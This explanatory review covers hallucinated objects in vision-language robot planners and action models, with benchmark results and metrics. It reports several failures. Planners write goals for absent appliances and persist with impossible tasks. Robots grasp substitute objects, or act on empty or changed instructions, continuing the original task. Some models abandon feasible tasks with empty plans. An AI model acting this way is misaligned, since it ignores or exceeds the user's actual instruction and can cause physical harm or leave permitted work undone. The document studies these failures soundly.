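# Hallucinated Objects and Assumed Room Layouts in Vision-Language Robot Planning and Navigation

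## What does it mean for a robot to plan around an object that is not there?

Household and service robots increasingly take instructions in ordinary language. A model trained on large amounts of text, and often images, turns a typed or spoken request and the robot's observations into steps for the robot to carry out. Such a model is called an embodied planner. Many embodied planners are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. Now and then a plan includes a refrigerator or a light switch that the home does not have. A hallucinated object is one that a plan or an answer treats as present, although neither the scene nor the robot's observations support it. The term goes back to research on automatic image captioning. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) used it for captions that mention things the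 picture does not show.

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as planners in simulated homes, gives the example of a robot told to put knives in the dishwasher in a kitchen that doesn't have one. A planner that cannot reconcile the request with the room may include the dishwasher in its plan anyway. The robot could then leave sharp knives in an empty cabinet or press on a bare wall as if it had buttons.

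### From the camera to the gripper

In the system that Chakraborty and colleagues describe, a camera photographs the kitchen and a perception module converts the picture into a list of objects, with each object's name, current state and possible states. A language model takes this list and the instruction and writes goals in Linear Temporal Logic, a formal notation for what should hold true over time. A goal assigns either a state to one object (the dishwasher is on) or a relation to two (the knives are inside the dishwasher). Further software turns the goals into actions and trajectories, and low-level skills, such as grasping a handle, drive the arm. Other planners skip the list and take the image directly.

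A working robot repeats this sequence many times. *VagueBench* (2026), a benchmark for such robots, expresses the planner as a function, zₜ = f(I, oₜ, hₜ), where I is the instruction, oₜ is what the robot observes at step t, hₜ is the interaction history so far, and zₜ is the plan. Carrying out zₜ changes the world and produces a new observation and a longer history, which the planner uses in the next round. The robot sees only part of its environment at any time, which roboticists call partial observability, so oₜ never covers the whole home. The formula also allows zₜ to name objects that do not appear in oₜ. A planner outputs text and can use any word, so it can write "dishwasher" after receiving a picture of bare cupboards.

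For the plan to work, the robot has to link the word "dishwasher" to a particular object it has perceived. Roboticists call this grounding. The object must also have the right affordance, meaning that it permits this robot to perform the required action. A dishwasher with a recessed handle, for example, may be easy for a person to open but impossible for a two-fingered gripper. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether robots decline unsuitable instructions, distinguishes these failures. A request involving a dishwasher that is not there fails at grounding, while a request to open one whose handle the gripper cannot hold fails at execution. The benchmark also has a category for false premises, which would cover an order to switch off a dishwasher that is present but not running.

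### How the dishwasher gets into the plan

The person may simply be mistaken. *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation benchmark, starts from the observation that people often make mistakes when they instruct robots, and that a well-formed but false instruction can lead a robot to hallucinate a similar object or to search indefinitely. Its test cases began as workable instructions. An automatic pipeline swaps the real target for a plausible one, and a VLM verifies that the new target is absent from the scene. (Confusingly, *VLN-NF* calls these "false-premise" instructions, where *The Yes-Man Syndrome* would speak of a missing referent.)

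The perception module can also introduce a dishwasher that is not there. If it mistakes a steel oven door for a dishwasher and adds a dishwasher to the list of objects, the planner may reason correctly from a false list. Chakraborty and colleagues formally define a hallucination as an output that mentions any object outside the scene's set of objects, or any state outside the permitted set, and their equations assume that the perception module lists only real objects. Their main tests give the planner the scene as text, which is a reasonable way to isolate the planner but leaves out the perception errors that any robot with a camera will meet. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, separates perception hallucinations from those in reasoning and execution, and stresses that errors spread from module to module. When a robot reaches for the door of a dishwasher that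 is not there, an observer cannot tell from its behaviour alone which module went wrong.

The planner can also introduce the missing object itself. If a person says only "clean up after dinner" and the camera shows no dishwasher, the planner may still write "load the dishwasher", because dinners often end that way in the text it was trained on. A model's language prior is what it expects from patterns in text, before it uses any image. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. A language model told that somebody has spilled a drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no help if the room has none or the robot cannot operate one.

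Rohrbach and colleagues found a way to tell whether an error comes from misreading the image or from a language prior, at least for captions. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then measured which model's predictions a captioning error resembled more. One caption described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image contained no fork. The image model had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Among the captioning systems they compared, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors consistent with the text model. These systems date from 2018, and their error rates do not carry over to present-day planners, although the method does.

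The instruction and the prior often act together. Chakraborty and colleagues gave small reasoning models a laundry task in a scene that listed a table, a cupboard and a plate. One model's written reasoning included the remark that the washing machine "isn't listed, which is a problem", followed by "Maybe it's implied but not listed", and ended with the suggestion that the machine was perhaps part of the scene. The error did not come from perception, because the list was correct and the model had processed it. In another test, the researchers removed both the soap and the washing machine from the scene, and models tended to add back the machine but not the soap. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards objects that occur together. It might equally reflect how much the task depends on each object, because they also report that removing core objects caused more hallucination than removing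 peripheral ones.

### Inventions, guesses and wrong names

Whether a dishwasher in a robot's plan is an error depends partly on what the robot has had the chance to see. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination using a picture of a chest of drawers. A caption that puts a mirror on top of the chest is an intrinsic hallucination, because the picture shows that it is false. A caption that mentions letters inside the drawers is an extrinsic hallucination, because the picture can't show whether it is true.

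The same distinction applies in the kitchen. If the robot has inspected the whole room and found no dishwasher, a plan that opens one contradicts the evidence. If the robot is standing in the doorway with half the kitchen out of sight, "there is probably a dishwasher next to the sink" is a fair guess. A captioning model has only a single picture, so it can't verify the letters in the drawer, but a robot can go and look. If the plan still relies on the dishwasher after the robot has searched the room without finding one, a guess that was reasonable at the door now contradicts what the robot has seen.

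Whether a plan contains a hallucinated object depends largely on the verb. *DeLTa* (2025), a system for handling transparent objects, gives its VLM planner a small set of actions that includes Pick, Place and LookFor. If there is no dishwasher, a plan to open one contains a hallucinated object, but a plan to look for one does not, because it leaves open whether one exists. Deciding how much evidence a robot needs before it moves from looking to opening is a hard problem of search under uncertainty. *DeLTa*'s planner infers the movable objects from the images and the command together, so in principle it could add an object to the known objects because the command mentions it, even if the images don't show it.

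Mislabelling is a different fault. Suppose a washing machine stands under the counter and the perception module labels it a dishwasher. The robot opens the door and puts the knives inside. Checking that some object exists at that spot would not catch the error, so the check has to cover what kind of object it is.

A planner can also seem to invent an object when it has only used a different name for a real one. Chakraborty and colleagues replaced object names in the scene list with synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket", and counted a hallucination whenever the output used the original word. One model wrote a goal about a bucket and, right after it, a goal about a pail. The slip matters in practice because software that matches names exactly will fail on the bucket. But since the pail exists, counting such slips as hallucinated objects would inflate the rate, so it helps that the researchers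 report this condition separately.

### Why planners came to rely on language models

Classical task planners search over explicit actions and constraints that somebody has to specify in advance. They are close to a planner that knows only the objects its engineers entered, which would have no language prior to mislead it. Language models seemed likely to remove much of the work of specification. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) showed that these models could generate sensible action plans for many everyday tasks without additional training, but that the plans fell short when applied naively in an embodied setting.

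Ahn and colleagues addressed that shortfall with SayCan. The robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The language model only scores each description by how probable it is as the next step for the instruction, p(description | instruction). A second function estimates the affordance score, which is the probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's current state, p(success | state, description). SayCan multiplies the two, carries out the skill with the highest product, appends that skill to the text and scores the whole list again, until "done" has the highest product.

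Suppose that after a spill, the language model assigns 0.5 to "pick up the vacuum cleaner" and 0.3 to "pick up the sponge". If no vacuum cleaner is in view, the chance of successfully picking one up might be 0.05, compared with 0.9 for the sponge. Multiplying the two numbers for each action gives 0.025 for the vacuum cleaner and 0.27 for the sponge, so the robot picks up the sponge.

In a mock office kitchen, human raters judged SayCan's plans correct for 84% of 101 instructions. When the researchers removed the affordance scores and used only the language scores, the figure fell to 67%. The gap was widest on eleven instructions that tested whether the system accounted for the current state of the robot and the room. The full system planned seven of these correctly, while the language-only version planned two. These figures cover all planning errors, so they do not show how many absent objects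 the affordance scores kept out of the plans.

The protection was only partial. For picking things up, SayCan used a function learned from camera images, which gave low scores when the object was not in view. For navigation, it assumed that the robot already knew where objects were, and it set the affordance score for putting something down at a constant 1.0. In the knives example, this scheme would check whether the knives are there but assume that the dishwasher is. SayCan avoided planning around nonexistent appliances mainly because its experiments used a closed list of 15 objects and 5 known locations, none of them a dishwasher. A planner that can name any object lacks that safeguard.

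Designers accept the risk because the same expectations help a robot find things. *Imagine Before Go* (2024) concerns object-goal navigation, the task of finding an object of a named kind in an unfamiliar building and stopping near it. The paper points out that couches typically appear with cushions and coffee tables, so a robot that has seen a couch can infer where a cushion is likely to be. A robot looking for a dishwasher does well to start near the sink, but without such expectations it would have no reason to try the kitchen before the bedroom.

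### Models that output movements directly

SayCan and its successors write out steps that a person can read, but vision-language-action models (VLAs) don't have to. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAs as mapping images, language and typically the robot's own state to physical actions, often within a single network trained end to end. Given the order about the knives, such a model produces a stream of motor commands, which contains no nouns to compare with a list of objects. The boundary is not sharp, since the same review classes NaVILA as a VLA even though it produces mid-level commands in language and leaves the walking to a separate controller.

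*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports the corresponding error in a VLA that had learned to pick up salad dressing. When the researchers removed the dressing, the arm still went to the dressing's usual place and closed on nothing. When they left the dressing there but replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the model made nearly the same movement. A language prior is therefore a poor explanation of its mistake, because the model hardly used the words and seems to have replayed a movement it had memorised for that scene. A planner that writes "dishwasher" into an empty kitchen, by contrast, is drawing on words, either the user's or those of its training text.

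The meaning of "hallucination" also depends on the kind of model. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines an action hallucination as an action that is physically invalid in the robot's current state, and a plan hallucination as a sequence of actions that fails the test for achieving the goal. Neither definition mentions objects, so driving an arm into a real, correctly recognised countertop would count as an action hallucination. A collision-free reach towards a missing dishwasher might not, although the sequence would still fail as a plan.

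## How often do planners invent objects, and what sets it off?

When a planner writes out its goals, researchers can count invented objects by comparing the objects it names with those in the scene. Chakraborty and colleagues did this for 12 language models in two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. They took their prompts from an existing benchmark, which pairs each task description with a list of the objects in the scene. On these prompts, most models seldom named an absent object. The researchers then altered the prompts so that the task and the scene disagreed, producing 2,574 test cases.

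They made four kinds of change. In the first, GPT-4o adds up to three absent household objects to the instruction without altering the task. In the example the researchers gave it, a request to put soap and clothes into the washing machine is rewritten to mention a dishwasher next to the machine and a vacuum cleaner that must not get in the way. A sensible planner would ignore both. The second change deletes an object that the task needs, such as the washing machine itself, from the scene list. The third replaces object names on the list with synonyms. The fourth replaces the entire list with one from an unrelated scene, so that a robot told to put a book on the shelf has only a scanner, a table and a floor. The researchers consider it correct to produce no plan when an object is missing or the scene contradicts the task.

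### Two ways of counting

The main measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues devised for image captions. For objects, it is the share of those mentioned that are absent from the scene:

CHAIR = (absent objects mentioned) / (all objects mentioned)

Suppose a kitchen contains knives, plates, a sink and a cabinet, and the planner writes three goals: the knives are in the dishwasher, the plates are in the dishwasher, and the dishwasher is on. The plan mentions three objects and only the dishwasher is absent, so CHAIR is 1/3, or about 33%, even though the robot cannot achieve any of the goals. If the planner adds that the cabinet is closed and the sink is clean, the plan mentions five objects and CHAIR falls to 20%, but the first three goals are still impossible.

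To allow for this effect of length, Chakraborty and colleagues also report POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), the share of objects known to be absent that the plan mentions. If the dishwasher is the only object checked, both versions of the plan score 100%. Neither measure gives the share of plans that would fail. A CHAIR of 37% means that 37% of the objects mentioned were absent, and those objects could be spread over many plans or concentrated in a few.

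### Results in VirtualHome

The table gives CHAIR for objects, in per cent, for six of the 12 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears twice because the researchers ran it with and without its "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Unmodified prompt | Absent object added to instruction | Needed object removed | Synonyms | Contradictory scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
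| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Contradictory scenes raised the hallucination rate more than any other condition for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In these scenes, the rate rose from 1.5% to 37.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 1.0% to 36.8% for GPT-4o, from 2.1% to 14.4% for Claude, and from 0.0% to 6.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

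The researchers conclude that larger models hallucinate less, but their results support this mainly for added objects, where Llama-3.3-70B has half the rate of Llama-3-8B. In contradictory scenes, the two models have almost the same rate despite a nearly ninefold difference in size, and Mistral Large (47.1%) does worse than both. Scale seems to help a model ignore an irrelevant object, such as a dishwasher, but it helps much less when the whole task depends on that object.

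All of these rates come from prompts designed to provoke errors. There is little evidence on how often a household robot would meet such a mismatch. *VLN-NF* cites a study in which people misremembered an item's location in about one in seven attempts, but an item that is not where its owner remembers is usually still somewhere in the house. The models in the table are also several generations old. Newer models still invent things in other settings. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described details of images they had not been given in over 60% of cases, although that test did not involve planning.

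### What counted as an invention

Some of the hallucinations in these totals are mild. In one case, the altered instruction was to place books on a shelf without bumping into the printer, but there was no printer. The model wrote a goal that the robot should not be touching the printer, and the researchers counted this as a hallucination. Avoiding a nonexistent printer does no harm, and the user's instruction implied that the printer was there.

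Using a synonym is an even weaker case of hallucination, since a planner that writes "bucket" when the list has "pail" has not invented an object. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst score, 31.0%, comes from the synonym condition, so it is weak evidence of how often the model invents appliances.

The tests with removed objects and contradictory scenes are closer to the real problem, but their instructions often name the missing object ("Place book on the shelf", with neither book nor shelf in the scene). The study therefore mostly measures whether a planner follows a false instruction. The results for unmodified prompts are probably a better guide to how often a planner adds an object, such as a dishwasher, unprompted. Rates on those prompts were below 6% for every model except an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, which reached 19.7%.

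### From a list to a camera

A robot with a camera has no correct list of objects to start from. In a small side experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues added absent objects to the instruction and measured how often three VLMs mentioned them in their plans when given the scene as an image, as text or as both. Gemma-3-12B mentioned 36.7% of them with the image alone, 33.0% with the text alone and 24.1% with both. The rates for the other two models, from the Qwen and Llama families, followed the same order. The researchers attribute the lower rate with both inputs to cross-checking between image and text. They tested only adding objects to the instruction, because the simulator's images still matched the scene; removing objects would have meant rebuilding the simulated rooms.

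In *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory for Embodied Question Answering?*, Pandey, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter VLM list the objects in each frame of a walk through simulated homes. Its precision, the share of listed object types that were actually in view, was 45.8%. CHAIR is one minus precision, so the list had a CHAIR of about 54% before any planner used it. Of the false entries, 57% were object types that appeared nowhere on the walk, and the rest were types that appeared in a different frame.

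Much of this was misnaming. The model often called a dining table a side table, and six types of furniture made up 61% of the false entries. When Pandey and colleagues translated the model's names into the benchmark's vocabulary, precision rose only to 56.7%. Sharper images combined with a fixed vocabulary raised the share of visible object types the model found from 24.1% to 50.1%, but left precision at 47.5%. Requiring repeated sightings did not help because the model kept making the same mistakes, so a robot that looks again to confirm a doubtful object may repeat its first error.

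Filtering out the object types that the model most often got wrong worked better, raising precision to 65.7%, but it also discarded some real objects. The share of questions about the home that were answerable from the lists using a fixed set of rules fell slightly, from 36.2% to 35.2%.

### Objects that usually go together

Chakraborty and colleagues first suggest that co-occurrence is a cause, with models adding objects that often appear alongside those in the scene. Their evidence is the laundry example, in which models restored the washing machine but not the soap. But the machine also matters more to the task, so the example only suggests that co-occurrence leads planners to invent objects.

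In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) ran tests on photographs, choosing three objects for each: one present, one absent and unrelated to the scene, and one absent but plausible. To find the plausible object, they computed pointwise mutual information for pairs of objects, PMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))], which is positive when two objects appear together more often than expected by chance. They summed each candidate's PMI with every object in the picture and chose the absent candidate with the highest total. For a baseball scene with a bat, a belt, sunglasses, a chair and a player, the plausible object was a baseball cap and the unrelated one was a statue.

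On one set of pictures, five open VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters correctly denied the presence of unrelated objects 86% to 98% of the time, but of plausible objects only 55% to 87% of the time. Poor image recognition alone would not explain this gap, since the models could usually tell that an unrelated object, such as a statue, was absent. Some of the gap may come from labeling errors, however. A detector and another VLM decided which objects were absent, and if both missed a small cap, a model that correctly reported it would be marked wrong. Such errors are more likely with plausible objects, because they are more often present.

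Two other studies from 2026 support this. *HII-DPO* edited prominent objects out of images and found that VLMs still named them, inferring them from the rest of the scene. Editing can leave traces that reveal the removed object, but *When Language Overwrites Vision* avoided that problem by selecting images that had a dining table and no person, cup or bottle. Its baseline model still frequently reported them.

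A false premise in the question caused more errors than co-occurrence. Khayatan and colleagues also asked about a detail of the plausible object as if it were there, such as which logo was on the batter's cap. The five models rejected the premise only 6% to 65% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly denied 97.2% of the unrelated objects and 81.5% of the plausible ones, but rejected just 64.8% of the false premises. The comparison is imperfect because the logo question also drops the yes-or-no format, so the model has to raise the objection itself. A planner told to put knives in a dishwasher has to do the same if there is no dishwasher.

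### Steps that the instruction leaves out

Chakraborty and colleagues also propose that models invent objects when they fill gaps in an instruction. A VirtualHome task might be to write an email, so the planner must infer steps such as turning on a computer and holding a keyboard. BEHAVIOR's instructions are closer to the final goals ("place a modem under a table"), and the researchers report lower hallucination rates there overall.

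The comparison between simulators is weak evidence about the effect of task wording, since the simulators differ in many other ways. The result also depends on the measure. In contradictory scenes, Gemma-2-9B had a CHAIR of 73.1% in BEHAVIOR and 52.6% in VirtualHome, and three other models were also worse in BEHAVIOR. Their POPE scores differed sharply in the opposite direction (for Gemma, 19.7% in BEHAVIOR and 66.8% in VirtualHome). One possible reason is that POPE includes questions about every object removed from the scene, including many that no sensible plan would mention, while CHAIR counts only objects in the plan. Literal instructions did not reliably prevent models from inventing objects.

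*VagueBench* tests gaps in instructions more directly. The researchers shortened detailed household instructions by removing whatever they considered unnecessary, so that "pick up the knife, cut the bread" became "cut the bread". Three annotators had to agree that each shortened version still meant the same thing. This produced 1,303 pairs of instructions for the AI2-THOR simulator, with the same surroundings within each pair. The researchers used them to test four VLMs and two ways of organising a planner's work.

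Success fell by about 8 percentage points on average with the shorter instructions. GPT-4o, the best performer, dropped from 49.1% to 39.5%. Leaving out information clearly makes planning harder, but *VagueBench* does not count hallucinated objects, so its results don't show whether it also makes planners invent them. Malformed or unworkable plans, which it does count, became more common for most of the models, but an invented object is only one of many things that could make a plan unworkable.

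Empty plans also became more frequent, rising from 10.3% to 18.9% for GPT-4o. These were failures, because the robot could have done the tasks. In the contradictory scenes of Chakraborty and colleagues, an empty plan was the correct answer, but GPT-4o often wrote goals for objects that did not exist. The simulators and prompts differ, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, GPT-4o gave up on some feasible tasks and persisted with some impossible ones, so a general instruction to be more careful would probably make it give up on more feasible tasks.

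*VagueBench* also reports a small trial with a real robot arm. The arm succeeded in 50% of ten trials when told to put "the two earphones from red and blue cubes" on the table, and in 10% when told to "put the earphones on the table". Ten trials are few, and it is debatable whether the two instructions are equivalent, because the shorter one omits how many earphones there are and where to find them.

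### Pressing on with an impossible task

The remaining explanation is that models invent objects because they try to complete whatever task they receive. Chakraborty and colleagues support this with the models' written reasoning. For example, the small model wrote that an unlisted washing machine was perhaps part of the scene. Such remarks are some evidence for the explanation, but they do not prove what caused the output.

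The two runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash are a better comparison because they use the same model. With thinking switched on, its CHAIR in contradictory scenes was about twice as high (36.0% against 18.4%), and it also did worse when a needed object was missing. Thinking reduced the rate for added objects and synonyms. Extra reasoning may help a model separate relevant objects from irrelevant ones, but also let it convince itself that a necessary object is present. This is only one model, though, and the study's comparisons of small reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts gave mixed results.

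The researchers also asked three smaller models to revise their plans after one of two kinds of feedback. With knowledge-augmented feedback, they told the models only that the answer was inconsistent with the scene. With what they call Self-Correcting Woodpecker, they named the absent objects. Naming the objects nearly solved the problem for objects added to the instruction. Qwen-14B's POPE score fell from 72.7% to 47.7% after the general feedback and to 0.3% after the feedback that named the absent objects.

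Hallucinations were much harder to correct in contradictory scenes. There, Qwen-14B's plans initially mentioned 70.7% of the absent objects the researchers asked about. That fell to 55.4% with the general message and 42.4% with the specific one, which named the objects that did not exist. Writing the specific message also requires knowing which objects are missing. The researchers knew because they had removed them, but a working robot would need a reliable check of its own.

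These results fit the idea that pressure to complete the task leads the model to invent objects, since it can drop an irrelevant dishwasher and still complete the task, but not if it drops everything the task needs. The results do not establish this, because the experiments never varied how strongly the prompt pushed the model towards completion, for instance by comparing the same prompt with and without explicit permission to decline.

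### Wrong plans made of real objects

A plan with no hallucinated objects can still be wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues checked how many of the VirtualHome outputs without hallucinated objects were refusals or empty plans, which they regarded as the only correct responses to a missing object or a contradictory scene. In contradictory scenes, refusals and empty plans made up 73.7% of these outputs for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19.0% for Llama-3.3-70B. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model that sometimes explained why it could not do the task.

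When a single needed object was missing, the figures were far lower, between 2.7% and 20.0% for the five models tested. This standard may be too strict. If the soap is missing, a plan to load the clothes without it is arguably acceptable, and the researchers describe a model as correctly omitting the soap in their own laundry example.

Other plans are harder to defend. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a scene with a bathroom and a shower, a model turned on the shower. When asked to pick up a cat and stroke it, the model acknowledged that there was no cat, then set a goal of picking up a pair of trousers. An order to wax the dust off a vehicle led to a plan to remove the dust from a bed and a door.

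Even ordinary prompts produced many wrong goals without any invented objects. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a CHAIR of 0.0% on the unmodified VirtualHome prompts, yet fewer than a quarter of the goals it wrote matched the benchmark's reference solutions, and it produced only about half of the reference goals. The shower plan would also score 0% on CHAIR. Software that only compared the plan's nouns with the scene list would accept the plan, and the robot would turn on the water.

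## What happens when such a plan is carried out?

A robot carrying out such a plan may substitute another object, as in the plan that Chakraborty and colleagues recorded, where the robot turns on a shower instead of a washing machine. It may also stop at the impossible step, keep searching or trying until its time runs out, or close its gripper on nothing and carry on as if it held the object. Stopping is usually the safest, because a person can then correct the plan. Substituting another object or carrying on without the object is more dangerous, because the robot keeps moving things around a room that no longer matches its plan. Most of the evidence comes from simulators. The main tests on physical robots used two tabletop arms and a small wheeled robot.

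### Plans that stop at an impossible step

Early research on language models as planners measured how often their plans would run. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* tested GPT-3 and similar models on 88 household tasks in VirtualHome, such as getting a glass of milk. A plan was executable if the simulator could parse every step and each step met common-sense conditions (a robot cannot take milk from a closed fridge). The simulator could parse a step only if it recognised the objects and the action was one of 42 permitted. Separately, ten people judged whether the steps would complete each task.

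For the largest GPT-3 model, 77.9% of these judgments were favourable, compared with 70.1% for plans written by people, who were limited to the simulator's restricted vocabulary. But only 7.8% of the model's plans were executable. For GPT-2, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, 39.4% of plans were executable but correctness was only 29.3%, often because the model ignored the task and copied the example plan in its prompt.

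GPT-3's low figure is not a rate of hallucinated objects, because many steps failed over their wording. The simulator could not parse "microwave the chocolate milk", and it needed "switch on TV" rather than "open TV". The models were also given no description of the room. The researchers replaced each step with the closest in meaning among 47,522 permitted steps, and chose a prompt example that resembled the task. Executability rose to 73.1%, while correctness fell to 66.1%. The method ended the plan early if no permitted step was close enough. Without that cut-off, the matching could turn a step that named a missing appliance into one that named a different appliance.

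These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show why a plan that sounds sensible may not run. How safe it is to stop also depends on when the robot stops. If software rejects "open the dishwasher" before the robot moves, the knives stay on the table, but if that step fails at the end of the plan, the robot is already holding them.

### Trying until time runs out

*VLN-NF* warned that a false instruction could set a robot searching indefinitely. A closely related failure occurs when the object a robot needs is present but unavailable. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the AI2-THOR simulator by starting some tasks with an occupied microwave, a used pan or a dirty cloth, without changing the instruction. In the microwave case, the planner assumes without evidence that the microwave is free.

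In one task, a planner called CAPEAM was told to microwave an egg and put it on the countertop. It kept repeating actions that were impossible while the microwave was occupied, and failed after 797 steps. The researchers then added their own module, also called ADAPT. Before certain actions, the module shows a VLM the current view beside reference pictures of the object in a usable and an unusable state. If the object looks unusable, a language model proposes a remedy, such as waiting or cleaning. With this module, CAPEAM waited for the microwave and finished the task in 206 steps.

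The module raised CAPEAM's success rate from 6.2% to 27.7% on tasks with unavailable objects in unfamiliar rooms. A rule-based alternative that could read the true state of every object from the simulator reached 46.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that recognising object states is the main difficulty. The gap between the two methods partly supports this conclusion, but the planner still failed more than half the time with perfect knowledge of object states.

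SayCan, the planner that weighs each skill by its chance of success, completed almost no tasks even when it was told which objects were really visible. Its success rate was 0.46% in familiar rooms and zero in unfamiliar ones across the whole benchmark, which includes tasks where every object is available.

In a simulator, an endless attempt uses only computing time. A physical robot would also drain its battery, and one that kept pushing a plate into a full microwave could break something. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and they caution that their benchmark leaves out physical uncertainty and human–robot interaction. A robot using their module might also wait when it should act.

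### Picking up something else

Robots controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs) have readily picked up the wrong object when the requested one was missing. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a physical arm by putting a single grocery item on a table and asking for a different one, such as telling the robot to put the mustard in the bin when only ketchup was on the table. The right response was to pick up nothing. Three VLAs from the π0 family picked up the wrong item, often in more than 75% of attempts.

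In a larger test with 100 attempts per model, the best of four standard VLAs left the wrong item alone about 40% of the time, and the other three did so 10% to 15% of the time. A version that first used a separate VLM to find the requested object, and hid everything else from the action model, reached about 95%. The action model therefore failed because nothing stopped it from grasping whatever was in front of it, not because it was unable to grasp.

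The training data probably explain much of this. Vo and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 demonstrations in which the requested object was always present, so a model could do well by grasping any object it saw. *Leap-VLA* (2026) makes the same criticism of VLAs trained only on successful demonstrations, and adds that they have no built-in way to stay idle. When Jang, Choi and colleagues gave six trained models an empty instruction in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), all six set the robot moving in every episode. For two of them, the instruction determined which task the robot performed but not whether it started to move. Further training a model to hold still stopped it from completing unrequested tasks, but did not reliably keep the robot still.

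Simulated arms make similar substitutions. When *LIBERO-PRO* replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name an object or destination that was not there. Across eight VLAs, the robot still completed the original task in 64.3% of runs on average, ranging from 32.0% for OpenVLA to 79.0% for its successor, OpenVLA-OFT.

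The remaining runs should not be counted as refusals. Hou and colleagues compared each run with one in which the same model, starting from the same position, received a valid instruction. They looked at cases where the model succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the impossible one, including instructions with contradictions or physically infeasible actions. In these failures, the gripper's approach to the original object still averaged 59% to 74% of its approach in the valid run, depending on the model. The researchers use the term Failed Persistence for this pattern, in which the robot pursues the original goal but fails to achieve it.

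The measure has limits, because reaching for the object is a reasonable start if only the destination is missing. The individual runs also varied widely, so some failures may have involved a real change of plan. But a benchmark that treats every failed task as a refusal will make these models look more cautious than they are.

The danger of a substitution depends on the objects. Using ketchup instead of mustard does little harm, but using drain cleaner instead of cooking oil could poison someone.

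### Carrying on with an empty gripper

The arm in *LIBERO-PRO* that reached for the missing salad dressing closed its gripper on air. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies what such a robot does next. It defines state hallucination as when a VLA continues to act as if it had achieved a robot–object state that it has not. In the paper's tests, the target is normally present, but the robot is not holding it.

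The researchers distinguish three events. In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes in free space without touching the target. A grasp that touches the object but slips does not count as one. In a transport hallucination, the closed gripper travels towards the destination after a failed grasp, leaving the object behind. In a place hallucination, the gripper opens at the destination without having held the object. In simulation, the researchers labelled events using the simulator's record of where the robot and objects were. On a physical robot, they relied on what they could observe of the interaction.

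The table gives the percentage of simulated attempts that ended in each result, before and after the researchers' correction. LIBERO-Plus varies the lighting and background of tabletop tasks, and RoboCasa simulates kitchens.

| Result | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus: before | After | π0.5, RoboCasa: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any state hallucination | 70.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| Grasp hallucination | 70.0 | 44.0 | 39.0 | 22.9 |
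| Transport hallucination | 38.0 | 20.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Place hallucination | 16.0 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Success without hallucination | 16.0 | 52.0 | 39.0 | 52.4 |

Before correction, every OpenVLA attempt with a state hallucination included an empty grasp, and in just over half of these attempts the robot then moved towards the destination without the object. π0.5 did the same after fewer than a fifth of its empty grasps, but the comparison is rough because the models ran in different simulators. In 10% of attempts, OpenVLA hallucinated but still completed the task.

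Lee and colleagues looked for a cause by examining which parts of the image the models attended to when choosing actions. In successful runs, attention concentrated on the gripper and the target. In failed runs with hallucinations, attention to those areas was weaker and spread more into the background. They illustrate this with representative runs, which suggest but do not establish that scattered attention causes the error.

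Their correction changes the models' internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They selected five features, each tied to a particular region of the image, that were most associated with hallucinated failures, and five associated with clean successes. Further training weakened the first group and strengthened the second. A cruder method, training the models away from the actions in failed runs, made hallucinations more common and reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero.

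The correction also helped on a physical Franka arm, where the rate of success without hallucination rose by an average of 20 percentage points over 50 attempts split between the two models. However, the sample is small, and OpenVLA still hallucinated in 44% of simulated attempts after correction. The tests covered only pick-and-place tasks.

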